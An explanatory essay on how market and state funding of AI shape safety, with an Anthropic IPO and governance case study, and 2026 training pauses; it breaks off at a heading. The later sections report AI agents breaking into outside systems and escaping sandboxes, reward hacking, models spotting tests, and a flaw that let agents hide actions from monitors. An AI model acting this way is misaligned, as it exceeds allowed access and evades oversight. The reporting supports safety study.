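# Market-driven and state-directed funding of AI development, and what each means for safety

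## What it means for markets or states to allocate AI resources

Developing artificial intelligence (AI) takes capital, computing power and skilled people, all of which are scarce. Under market-driven allocation, private investors and firms decide which projects get these resources, mainly based on expected profit. Under state-directed allocation, governments decide, through plans, public funding, public ownership or direct instructions. The United States is the usual example of market-driven allocation, and China of state-directed allocation. People disagree about which method produces capable systems faster and which produces safer ones.

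No country leaves the allocation of AI resources entirely to markets or entirely to the state. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, cites a count of 286 Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges. It also notes that the American government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A single project can also combine private and public resources. For example, a private company may rent chips in a publicly funded data centre and hire graduates of state universities.

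Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is the most visible resource because a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Managers inside a laboratory then divide the chips, money and staff it receives between making the next model more capable and safety work, which includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, finding out why it misbehaves and protecting it from theft. Time that a researcher spends testing the current model is not available for building the next one. How much a laboratory receives and how much of that goes to safety are therefore separate decisions, and different people may make them.

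### From a fund or a plan to a laboratory

Venture capital is money that investors put into young firms in return for shares. Most of it comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, who leave the choice of investments to the fund's general partner. The general partner commonly takes a yearly fee and about a fifth of any profit. A fund usually lasts around ten years, so the general partner has to sell the fund's shares within that time, either to a larger company or on the stock market.

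General partners invest in stages. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) explain why in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, using a simple calculation. Suppose a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, and is otherwise worth nothing. It returns $100 on average, so it isn't worth funding. Now suppose the investor can run an experiment first. The result is good one time in ten, and after a good result the project's chance of success is 10%. The project is then worth $1,000 on average, which is $890 more than it costs. Since a good result comes only one time in ten, the experiment is worth buying at any price below $89. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor can now stop before spending the $110 if the result is bad.

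In American data for 1985 to 2009, Kerr and colleagues found that about 55% of venture-backed start-ups ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all gross returns. They estimated the final value of many of these firms, but the result held under a wide range of assumptions. Experienced investors could not tell the two groups apart in advance. At one large and successful firm, partners' scores for start-ups at the time of the first investment had a correlation of only 0.1 with eventual returns.

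This way of working suits some technologies much better than others. Venture funds largely withdrew from biofuels and solar power after finding that a start-up has to build a full-sized plant before anyone knows whether the business works. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that as early experiments became cheaper in other industries, investors spread small sums over more start-ups, with little oversight. Complex technologies, where a first experiment costs more and reveals less, got a smaller share. A frontier model looks rather like the solar plant in this respect, which is one reason why large technology companies and the public capital markets, and not venture funds alone, pay for so much of American AI.

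The overall effect of venture funding on safety is hard to predict. A fund can lose only what it invested, however much damage a firm does to other people, so a gamble with an enormous upside and a disastrous downside looks better to the fund than to everybody else. But a fund that depends on one great success has a lot to lose if an accident destroys that firm. This incentive to avoid accidents is much weaker if the investors expect to sell their shares before one happens.

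Under a state plan, money goes through more steps before it reaches a laboratory than it does in a market. In outline, the central government announces a target, such as a domestic model by a certain year or a certain quantity of compute. Ministries turn the target into programmes with budgets and rules about who may apply. Provinces and cities, which have their own targets to meet, offer land, cheap electricity, tax relief and grants to attract firms. State banks lend to the firms, and state funds buy shares in them. In China, these state funds are often government guidance funds, which are public investment funds that serve industrial policy.

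According to CSIS, 80% of Chinese government support comes from local governments rather than a single central planner, and it often goes to whole sectors, so firms compete hard for it. In electric vehicles, total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. Support is also often brief. While 24.5% of supported industries receive it for more than a decade, 34% receive it for only one year, and investors cannot easily tell the two groups apart. A laboratory that depends on public money may feel as much pressure to show quick results as one that needs another round of venture capital.

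### Hayek, Arrow and Kornai

The best-known argument against central allocation is that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people. Hayek (1945) made it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, where he pointed out that all economic activity involves planning, and that the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for everyone or many people should plan separately. A planner would need to know, for example, that a particular ship has an empty hold or that a particular machine stands idle on Tuesdays. Most of this knowledge cannot go into statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people adjust to one another's circumstances without collecting this knowledge in one place. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users economise, and hardly any of them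 need to know which happened.

The argument about tin extends easily to AI chips. When advanced chips become more expensive to rent, a software company switches to a smaller model and a laboratory drops its weakest experiment, without a ministry having to find out how much an hour of compute is worth to either of them.

Hayek granted that well-chosen experts may command scientific knowledge better than anyone else, though somebody still has to choose them. Much of the knowledge that matters in AI is scientific. He also described a middle arrangement between planning and competition, in which organised industries do the planning, which he called monopoly. American AI partly fits this description. According to CSIS, Google, Microsoft and Amazon together account for more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure.

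Markets have a different weakness when the product is knowledge. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Arrow (1962) gave three reasons to expect private firms to spend too little on research. First, research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against failure because the insurance would weaken the incentive to succeed. Second, inventors cannot keep a discovery to themselves, because using it reveals part of it and employees take what they know to other jobs. Third, a discovery can serve any number of users at almost no extra cost, so any price on it keeps some people from using it. Selling information is also paradoxical, because buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay.

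Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers. He concluded that the government, or some other body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", would have to finance research for society to get the right amount. He also argued that the case for relying on prices is weaker in research, because researchers choose their next step best when they can see everyone else's results in detail, and a price cannot replace that information.

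Safety research closely fits Arrow's description, although he was not writing about AI. A method for detecting deception in a model would help every developer, but its inventor could charge few of them for it. Much of its value would come from the accidents it prevented.

Arrow did not think public funding solved the problem, either. He reported the view of Charles Hitch, a fellow RAND Corporation economist, that governments are biased against risky inventions and centralise too much. Hitch's comment, printed with Arrow's chapter, gives an example from military aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense, the Army Air Corps flew them against each other, and the losers lost the money they had invested. Later, the Air Force chose among drawings and paid the winner's costs. Companies exaggerated what their designs could do, the Air Force tended to favour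 the most optimistic, and competition ended once it had picked one. The Air Force changed its approach because developing a new aircraft or missile had come to cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, too much to fund several competing versions. A government that funds a large AI model has to make the same choice between backing several rivals and picking one from written proposals.

A single developer may also have less reason to innovate. In Arrow's model, a monopolist already earns a profit *P* and could earn *P′* after an invention that cuts costs drastically. It gains only *P′ − P* from inventing, because the new profit replaces the old. An outside inventor who licenses the same invention to competing firms can collect the whole of *P′*. Arrow allowed that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the value of its inventions, which would strengthen its incentive to invent.

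The third argument concerns what happens when a project fails. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, the Hungarian economist Kornai (1986) defined a soft budget constraint as one that appears when an organisation can spend more than it earns because somebody else, typically the state, will cover the difference. The constraint is softer when a rescue seems more likely. The help can be subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit, and it makes managers respond less to prices and waste more. Kornai studied Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, and saw a milder form in mixed economies. According to Kornai's 2014 study, also called *The Soft Budget Constraint*, the damage begins when people come to expect rescue, and a single rescue is not enough to cause it.

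Staged venture funding imposes a fairly hard budget constraint, since the general partner can decline to pay for the next round. Officials find it more difficult to cut off a failing state firm. *Soft Budget Constraints and State Capitalism* offers the explanation that the bureaucrats who supervise such a firm prefer to keep it alive and hope for a recovery, because privatising it would mean admitting the loss and their own failure. A leading private AI laboratory's budget constraint would also soften if investors came to believe that Washington would never let it go under.

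### A test that pays for society and not for the firm

Hayek's case for prices covers things that have a price, which the risk a developer imposes on strangers usually doesn't. Economists call this risk an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that decision-makers leave out because it falls on other people.

Suppose a safety test costs a firm $1 billion and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the firm $20 billion and everyone else $500 billion. The test is worth 1% of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion, to the firm, which would lose $0.8 billion by running it. It is worth 1% of $520 billion, or $5.2 billion, to society as a whole, for a net gain of $4.2 billion. A firm that follows its own interest skips the test, even if nobody there is careless or ill-informed.

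Courts can close the gap by making the firm pay at least $80 billion of the outsiders' losses. That would raise the accident's cost to the firm to $100 billion, the point at which the test breaks even, but it works only if the firm has $100 billion to lose. A government could also pay $0.8 billion towards the test, or require it. A soft budget constraint widens the gap, because a firm that expects the state to cover its own $20 billion loss as well gains nothing from the test.

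In economic theory, a state planner counts the whole $520 billion and runs the test, but real officials also consider their careers. Suppose a province owns the firm and its governor wins promotion by delivering growth. A tenth of the outsiders' losses would fall inside the province, bringing its total losses to $70 billion, and there is a one-in-five chance that any accident would happen before the governor moves on. The governor then counts only a fifth of that total, or $14 billion, and values the test at $0.14 billion, slightly less than the private firm did. These fractions are invented, and others would give a different answer. A governor who expected to go to prison over a disaster might demand far more testing than this calculation justifies. Still, public ownership alone does not ensure that outsiders' losses are counted. Someone must have a reason to count them, whether a court,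 a regulator independent of the owner, or voters who would hear about the accident.

A race with a prize for finishing first widens the gap under both market and state funding, because the test then delays the developer as well as costing money.

### What would show that one system is safer

Test results, the obvious evidence, have become harder to trust. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A good score may therefore hide a dangerous ability. Incident records avoid that problem, but they include only what somebody disclosed, so a country with a free press and companies that disclose accidents can look more dangerous than one where accidents stay secret.

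Delays and other sacrifices that a developer accepts are more telling, because they are hard to fake. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Even so, a company can claim that a delay with commercial causes was due to caution. Safety spending should be the most direct measure if everyone counted it the same way. But training a model to follow instructions reliably is both safety work and product work, and an accountant could record it as either.

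Another consideration is outside checks, meaning whether anyone independent of the developer can examine a model and stop its release. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues write that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. Because a company can rewrite its own framework at will, the framework is weaker evidence of an outside check than an inspector who can block a release.

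Even with good measures, comparing China with the United States would not isolate the effect of funding. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, so a Chinese laboratory may release fewer or smaller models regardless of who funds it. A developer behind the frontier can also learn from the leaders' mistakes, and if its models are less capable, it may reasonably test them less for the most extreme dangers. The two political systems differ in who may object, publish or sue. China also generates more electricity, with 31.7% of the world's supply in 2023 by CSIS's figures, more than twice the American output.

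China and the United States are hard to compare even on AI use, which is easier to measure than safety. In figures cited by CSIS, China leads in the share of organisations using generative AI (83% against 65% in a 2024 survey), but the United States leads in the share of working-age people using AI (26.3% against 15.4% in a Microsoft estimate from November 2025). Better evidence of how funding affects safety comes from cases where the funding varies within one country, such as a company that takes state money after years without it, or rival laboratories that answer to different owners. Even in these cases something else usually varies too, often the capability of the models.

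## Anthropic: from venture capital to a stock-market listing

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Its seven founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because they doubted it would develop AI safely, and started Anthropic in 2021, according to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Anthropic is a US public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In November 2026 it became the first major developer of frontier models to sell shares on a stock exchange, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Before the sale, it had to publish its accounts, its compute contracts and the rules on who controls it.

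### Investors who also sell it compute

The founders began by raising hundreds of millions of dollars. One early backer was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

Much larger sums came from technology companies. By the middle of 2024, Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, and Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* questioned whether its safety-minded structure could withstand pressure from such large investors. Amazon has since committed up to $33 billion, by Augment's count, with part of it dependent on milestones. This resembles the staged investment that Kerr and colleagues describe, except that Amazon also rents chips to Anthropic. In a similar arrangement in late 2025,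 Microsoft and Nvidia planned to invest up to $15 billion after Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*.

Financial investors invested alongside them. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic gets $13Bn in latest round, valuation triples to $183Bn* (2025) reports that the company raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and $13 billion that September. Investors in the second round included the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. Funds like these often supply venture capital as limited partners, but here they bought shares directly. Two governments therefore own part of a company that is usually treated as an example of market-driven funding, although they invested for a return and do not direct its work.

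By May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and on 18 November it sold shares to the public at $83 each. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company sold about 956 million shares, worth $79.4 billion at that price, and that existing holders sold about 24 million. A report by the American broadcaster NPR, carried by KBBI, confirms the price and identifies those holders as the seven founders, who each received about $280 million. Seven business partners (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares privately, taking the total above $107 billion. All seven make chips or rent out computing power, so some of their money is likely to come back to them as sales. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reported that the shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, which valued the company at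 around $2 trillion.

### The operating loss and the accounting loss

On 26 October, Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter figures on 2 November. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.58 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Against that revenue, Anthropic had operating costs of $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Its operating loss was $1.26 billion, compared with $5.22 billion a year earlier. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. It then lost $567 million in the third, mainly because it spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which costs far more than capacity under multi-year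 contracts, and recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme.

The net loss for the same nine months was $104 billion, and almost all of the difference came from accounting. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, an investor might lend $1 billion on a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion. If those shares rise to $10 billion, so does the value of the note, and the borrower records a $9 billion loss without paying anybody. Changes of this kind, on notes and other instruments, came to $94.3 billion. A further $10.4 billion came mostly from the accounting for financing agreements with partners. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* explains that $72.4 billion of the first-half net loss of about $80 billion was a charge on the convertible notes, although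 Business Today blamed the loss largely on computing costs.

Investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic since its founding, and at the end of September it still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. Anthropic had an operating loss of about $0.7 billion in the same period, partly because that figure includes the cost of paying staff in shares.

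### Nearly $900 billion of promised spending

Anthropic's compute contracts are much larger than anything else in its accounts. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November the company had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due by the end of September 2027, and much of the rest is spread out to 2045. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic will spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by some point in 2029. The SpaceX contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity.

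Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the higher totals include contracts it could cancel or has only planned.

Large fixed bills could push a company to release models before testing them properly. The risk is greater in AI because products age quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that holds back a new model must keep paying for chips while customers lose interest in the old one.

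Some rough arithmetic shows how strong this pressure is. After the share sale, Anthropic had about $237 billion, including some $105 billion of new money. Its commitments through 2030 come to $447.5 billion, so it has to find another $210 billion, or around $50 billion a year. Costs other than compute were about $21 billion a year. It therefore needs annual sales of roughly $71 billion to pay its bills without raising more money. At the end of October sales were running at $81 billion a year, so they could fall by about an eighth before the company ran short. This estimate ignores any growth in other costs and the contracts that Anthropic could cancel.

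Anthropic could afford a single delay. If holding back a model for six months cut sales by 30%, which is a guess, Anthropic would lose about $12 billion, or a twentieth of its cash. Falling behind a rival for several years would be far worse. The commitments therefore give Anthropic a strong reason to stay near the front, but only a weak reason to rush any particular release. The reason to rush would become stronger if prices kept falling. The price of processing text with AI has dropped 97% since the end of 2024, according to data from the research firm Morningstar cited by Yeni Şafak.

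Anthropic's suppliers might also help it through a bad year. Google and Amazon own shares in it, sell it compute and resell its models, so if it failed they would lose both an investment and a large customer. That gives them a reason to ease its payments or invest more. In Kornai's soft budget constraint the rescuer is usually a state, but suppliers with this much at stake could have the same effect. The ties could also spread losses, which worries the International Monetary Fund. Two customers already provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. Both companies also sell Anthropic compute.

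### Who controls the company

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares. General votes in the table below are votes on shareholder proposals and on directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
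| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can usually decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot decide alone. The founders also own ordinary Class A shares, which give each another 1.6% of the vote, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agreed, they would cast about 61% of the general vote.

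Even so, these votes do not give the founders a majority of the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and bring expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who advised Anthropic, presents the trust as a way to adapt corporate governance to a technology with unusual risks. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, directors appointed by the trust became a majority in April 2026.

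Management decides on releases from day to day. The board can stop a release, but the trust cannot do so directly. If the trust objected to a release and its own directors did nothing, it would have to replace them and hope that the new majority acted in time. It would have to remove Amodei the same way. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported a 2023 statement by an Anthropic spokesperson that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. Directors ordinarily can. Public shareholders and business partners can neither stop a release nor dismiss the chief executive, but managers have reason to listen to the partners because they supply the chips.

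OpenAI's history suggests that a board's legal powers may not be enough. Its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable shares objected, and he returned within five days. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and many of them would also have money at stake if its board dismissed Amodei.

The trust's independence also depends on who can change its powers. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post from 2024, shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and Anthropic had not published the details. In June 2026, a large enough majority of investors could still end the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as giving the founders and employees, acting together, the power to overrule the trust.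 On that reading, the people the trust is supposed to check can remove it, but outside shareholders seeking higher profits cannot. Each founder's stake was worth more than $19 billion at the offer price. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, however, the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price.

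Limited expertise is another weakness. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. People with these backgrounds could not easily challenge Anthropic's researchers on whether a model is safe unless the committee had its own technical advisers.

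The founders' voting power could also end. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a 450-day period begins if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. When that period ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A shareholders would then decide general votes, and the trust would keep its board majority as long as the Class T share remained in place.

### Do customers and investors pay for safety?

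In the filing, Anthropic describes its culture as one in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". If buyers pay more for safety, a private laboratory can afford more safety work without government help.

Customers pay for dependability. When OpenAI's leadership crisis began in 2023, companies that had built products entirely on its GPT-4 model looked for a second supplier, and TheWrap reported that Anthropic was well placed to become one. Businesses also want a model that won't leak their records or act outside its instructions. But these demands cover only harm to the customer. A bank, for instance, gains very little from a safeguard against biological weapons. Harm to strangers made up by far the largest part of the losses in the earlier example of the $1 billion test.

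Anthropic's quarterly sales growth fell from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this to the poor reception of several Claude models, problems with data retention and a strong new model from OpenAI. In September, Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20%, after a larger cut by OpenAI. On one platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, yet Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Some customers evidently pay a lot extra for Claude, but the figures do not show how much of that is for safety and how much is for better code.

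Anthropic sold its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78, and investors asked for several times the number on offer. They did so even though the company had warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, at a cost to shareholders, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors would value the stock lower because of that purpose. The demand is weak evidence that investors reward safety, because revenue had grown about thirteenfold in a year, which would have attracted buyers to almost any company. One research firm also expected about 28% of the offering to go to funds that track stock indexes, which buy whatever the index contains. How the share price moves after Anthropic gives up revenue for a safety reason would be a better test.

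### Competition and the pledge to pause

Anthropic argues in the filing that making AI safer requires more powerful AI, a position that The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls a paradox. The argument makes sense if researchers can find the faults of advanced models only by studying advanced models. It also gives the company a safety reason for nearly everything it would do to make money. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School, who studies technology and entrepreneurship, objects that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI even though it admits that safety may not keep up. According to the article, Anthropic also admits in the filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

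The speed would come from using AI to build the next generation of AI. According to Mowshowitz, this is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also warns that its precautions may slow its models' progress while less cautious rivals move ahead. In September, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not do so alone. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, and it wants any limit on the pace of development to apply to everyone.

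Anthropic had already changed its rules to match this position. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead of the pledge.

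The argument for the change is that when one laboratory stops alone, its rivals carry on, and the most capable models end up in worse hands if those rivals are less careful. The newsletter Transformer called its article on the new policy *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), and the wording of the exception supports that title, because a developer seldom has a significant lead. KBBI describes Anthropic and OpenAI as neck and neck, and Yeni Şafak notes that neither of them, nor Google, has led the paid market for long. If every laboratory adopted the same exception, none would have to pause in a close race, which is when the pressure to skip a test is greatest.

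Anthropic can still choose to pause, and in the summer of 2026 it paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. The founders' votes and the trust make it hard for shareholders to punish such a decision, but they do not protect the company from a rival that keeps training.

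## The 2026 pauses: when American laboratories slowed down

In 2026, Anthropic stopped some of its work, OpenAI halted training twice and shelved a model, and Meta delayed a model. Many of these decisions followed a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Developers do this after pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous dataset. During reinforcement learning, a model that can run programs usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with little or no access to outside systems.

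| When (2026) | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month |
| After the July incident | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
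| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Still on hold on 30 November |

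### OpenAI stops twice

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then decided case by case what could safely resume. OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the largest planned run was still on hold.

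OpenAI was also worried about Astra, a new model that was not involved in the incident. The company's Preparedness Framework, a rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level and was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet new security controls (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

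The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and argued that it was now safe enough to release. Its evidence included a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI released Astra in early September while still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

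Later that month, a different research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. News agencies gave another reason for the pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report, *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, linked it to OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. But the pause probably began around 20 September, before that disclosure.

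OpenAI used those days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its sandboxes. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. On 22 October, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, described further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

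In September, OpenAI also dropped its plan to launch Astra's successor after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving it may have cost OpenAI more than either training pause, because the company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release. Meta also held back a model from its Muse family over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

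### Anthropic slows down before and after July

Some of Anthropic's pauses came months before the summer's incidents. In February, it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was reward hacking, or finding ways to score well without doing the task. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

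An Anthropic experiment suggests why such faults matter. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat at, then placed it in simulated cybersecurity tests. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports checking tasks before training, but it cannot show how much harm the April freeze prevented.

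The checks did not prevent every incident. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended internal tests, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. The company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 31 August the tests and most training had resumed, though some high-risk tasks were still awaiting manual review.

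In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was too slow. The company had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could detect misuse better. For 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic would not use it for research on making later models more capable.

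### What the delays cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a sum. It did estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A laboratory running a model on 1,000 chips would therefore need about 200 more to monitor it. Unlike a pause, which is temporary, monitoring requires this extra computing power for as long as it continues.

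Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. The shift began in April and had largely ended by early summer. For the autumn delay, the company moved dozens more engineers, with over 100 others to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but it is small relative to the overall pace of development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. At that rate, the 46 weeks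 left in a year after a six-week delay would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. This calculation overstates the loss, because smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

### Who could order a pause at OpenAI

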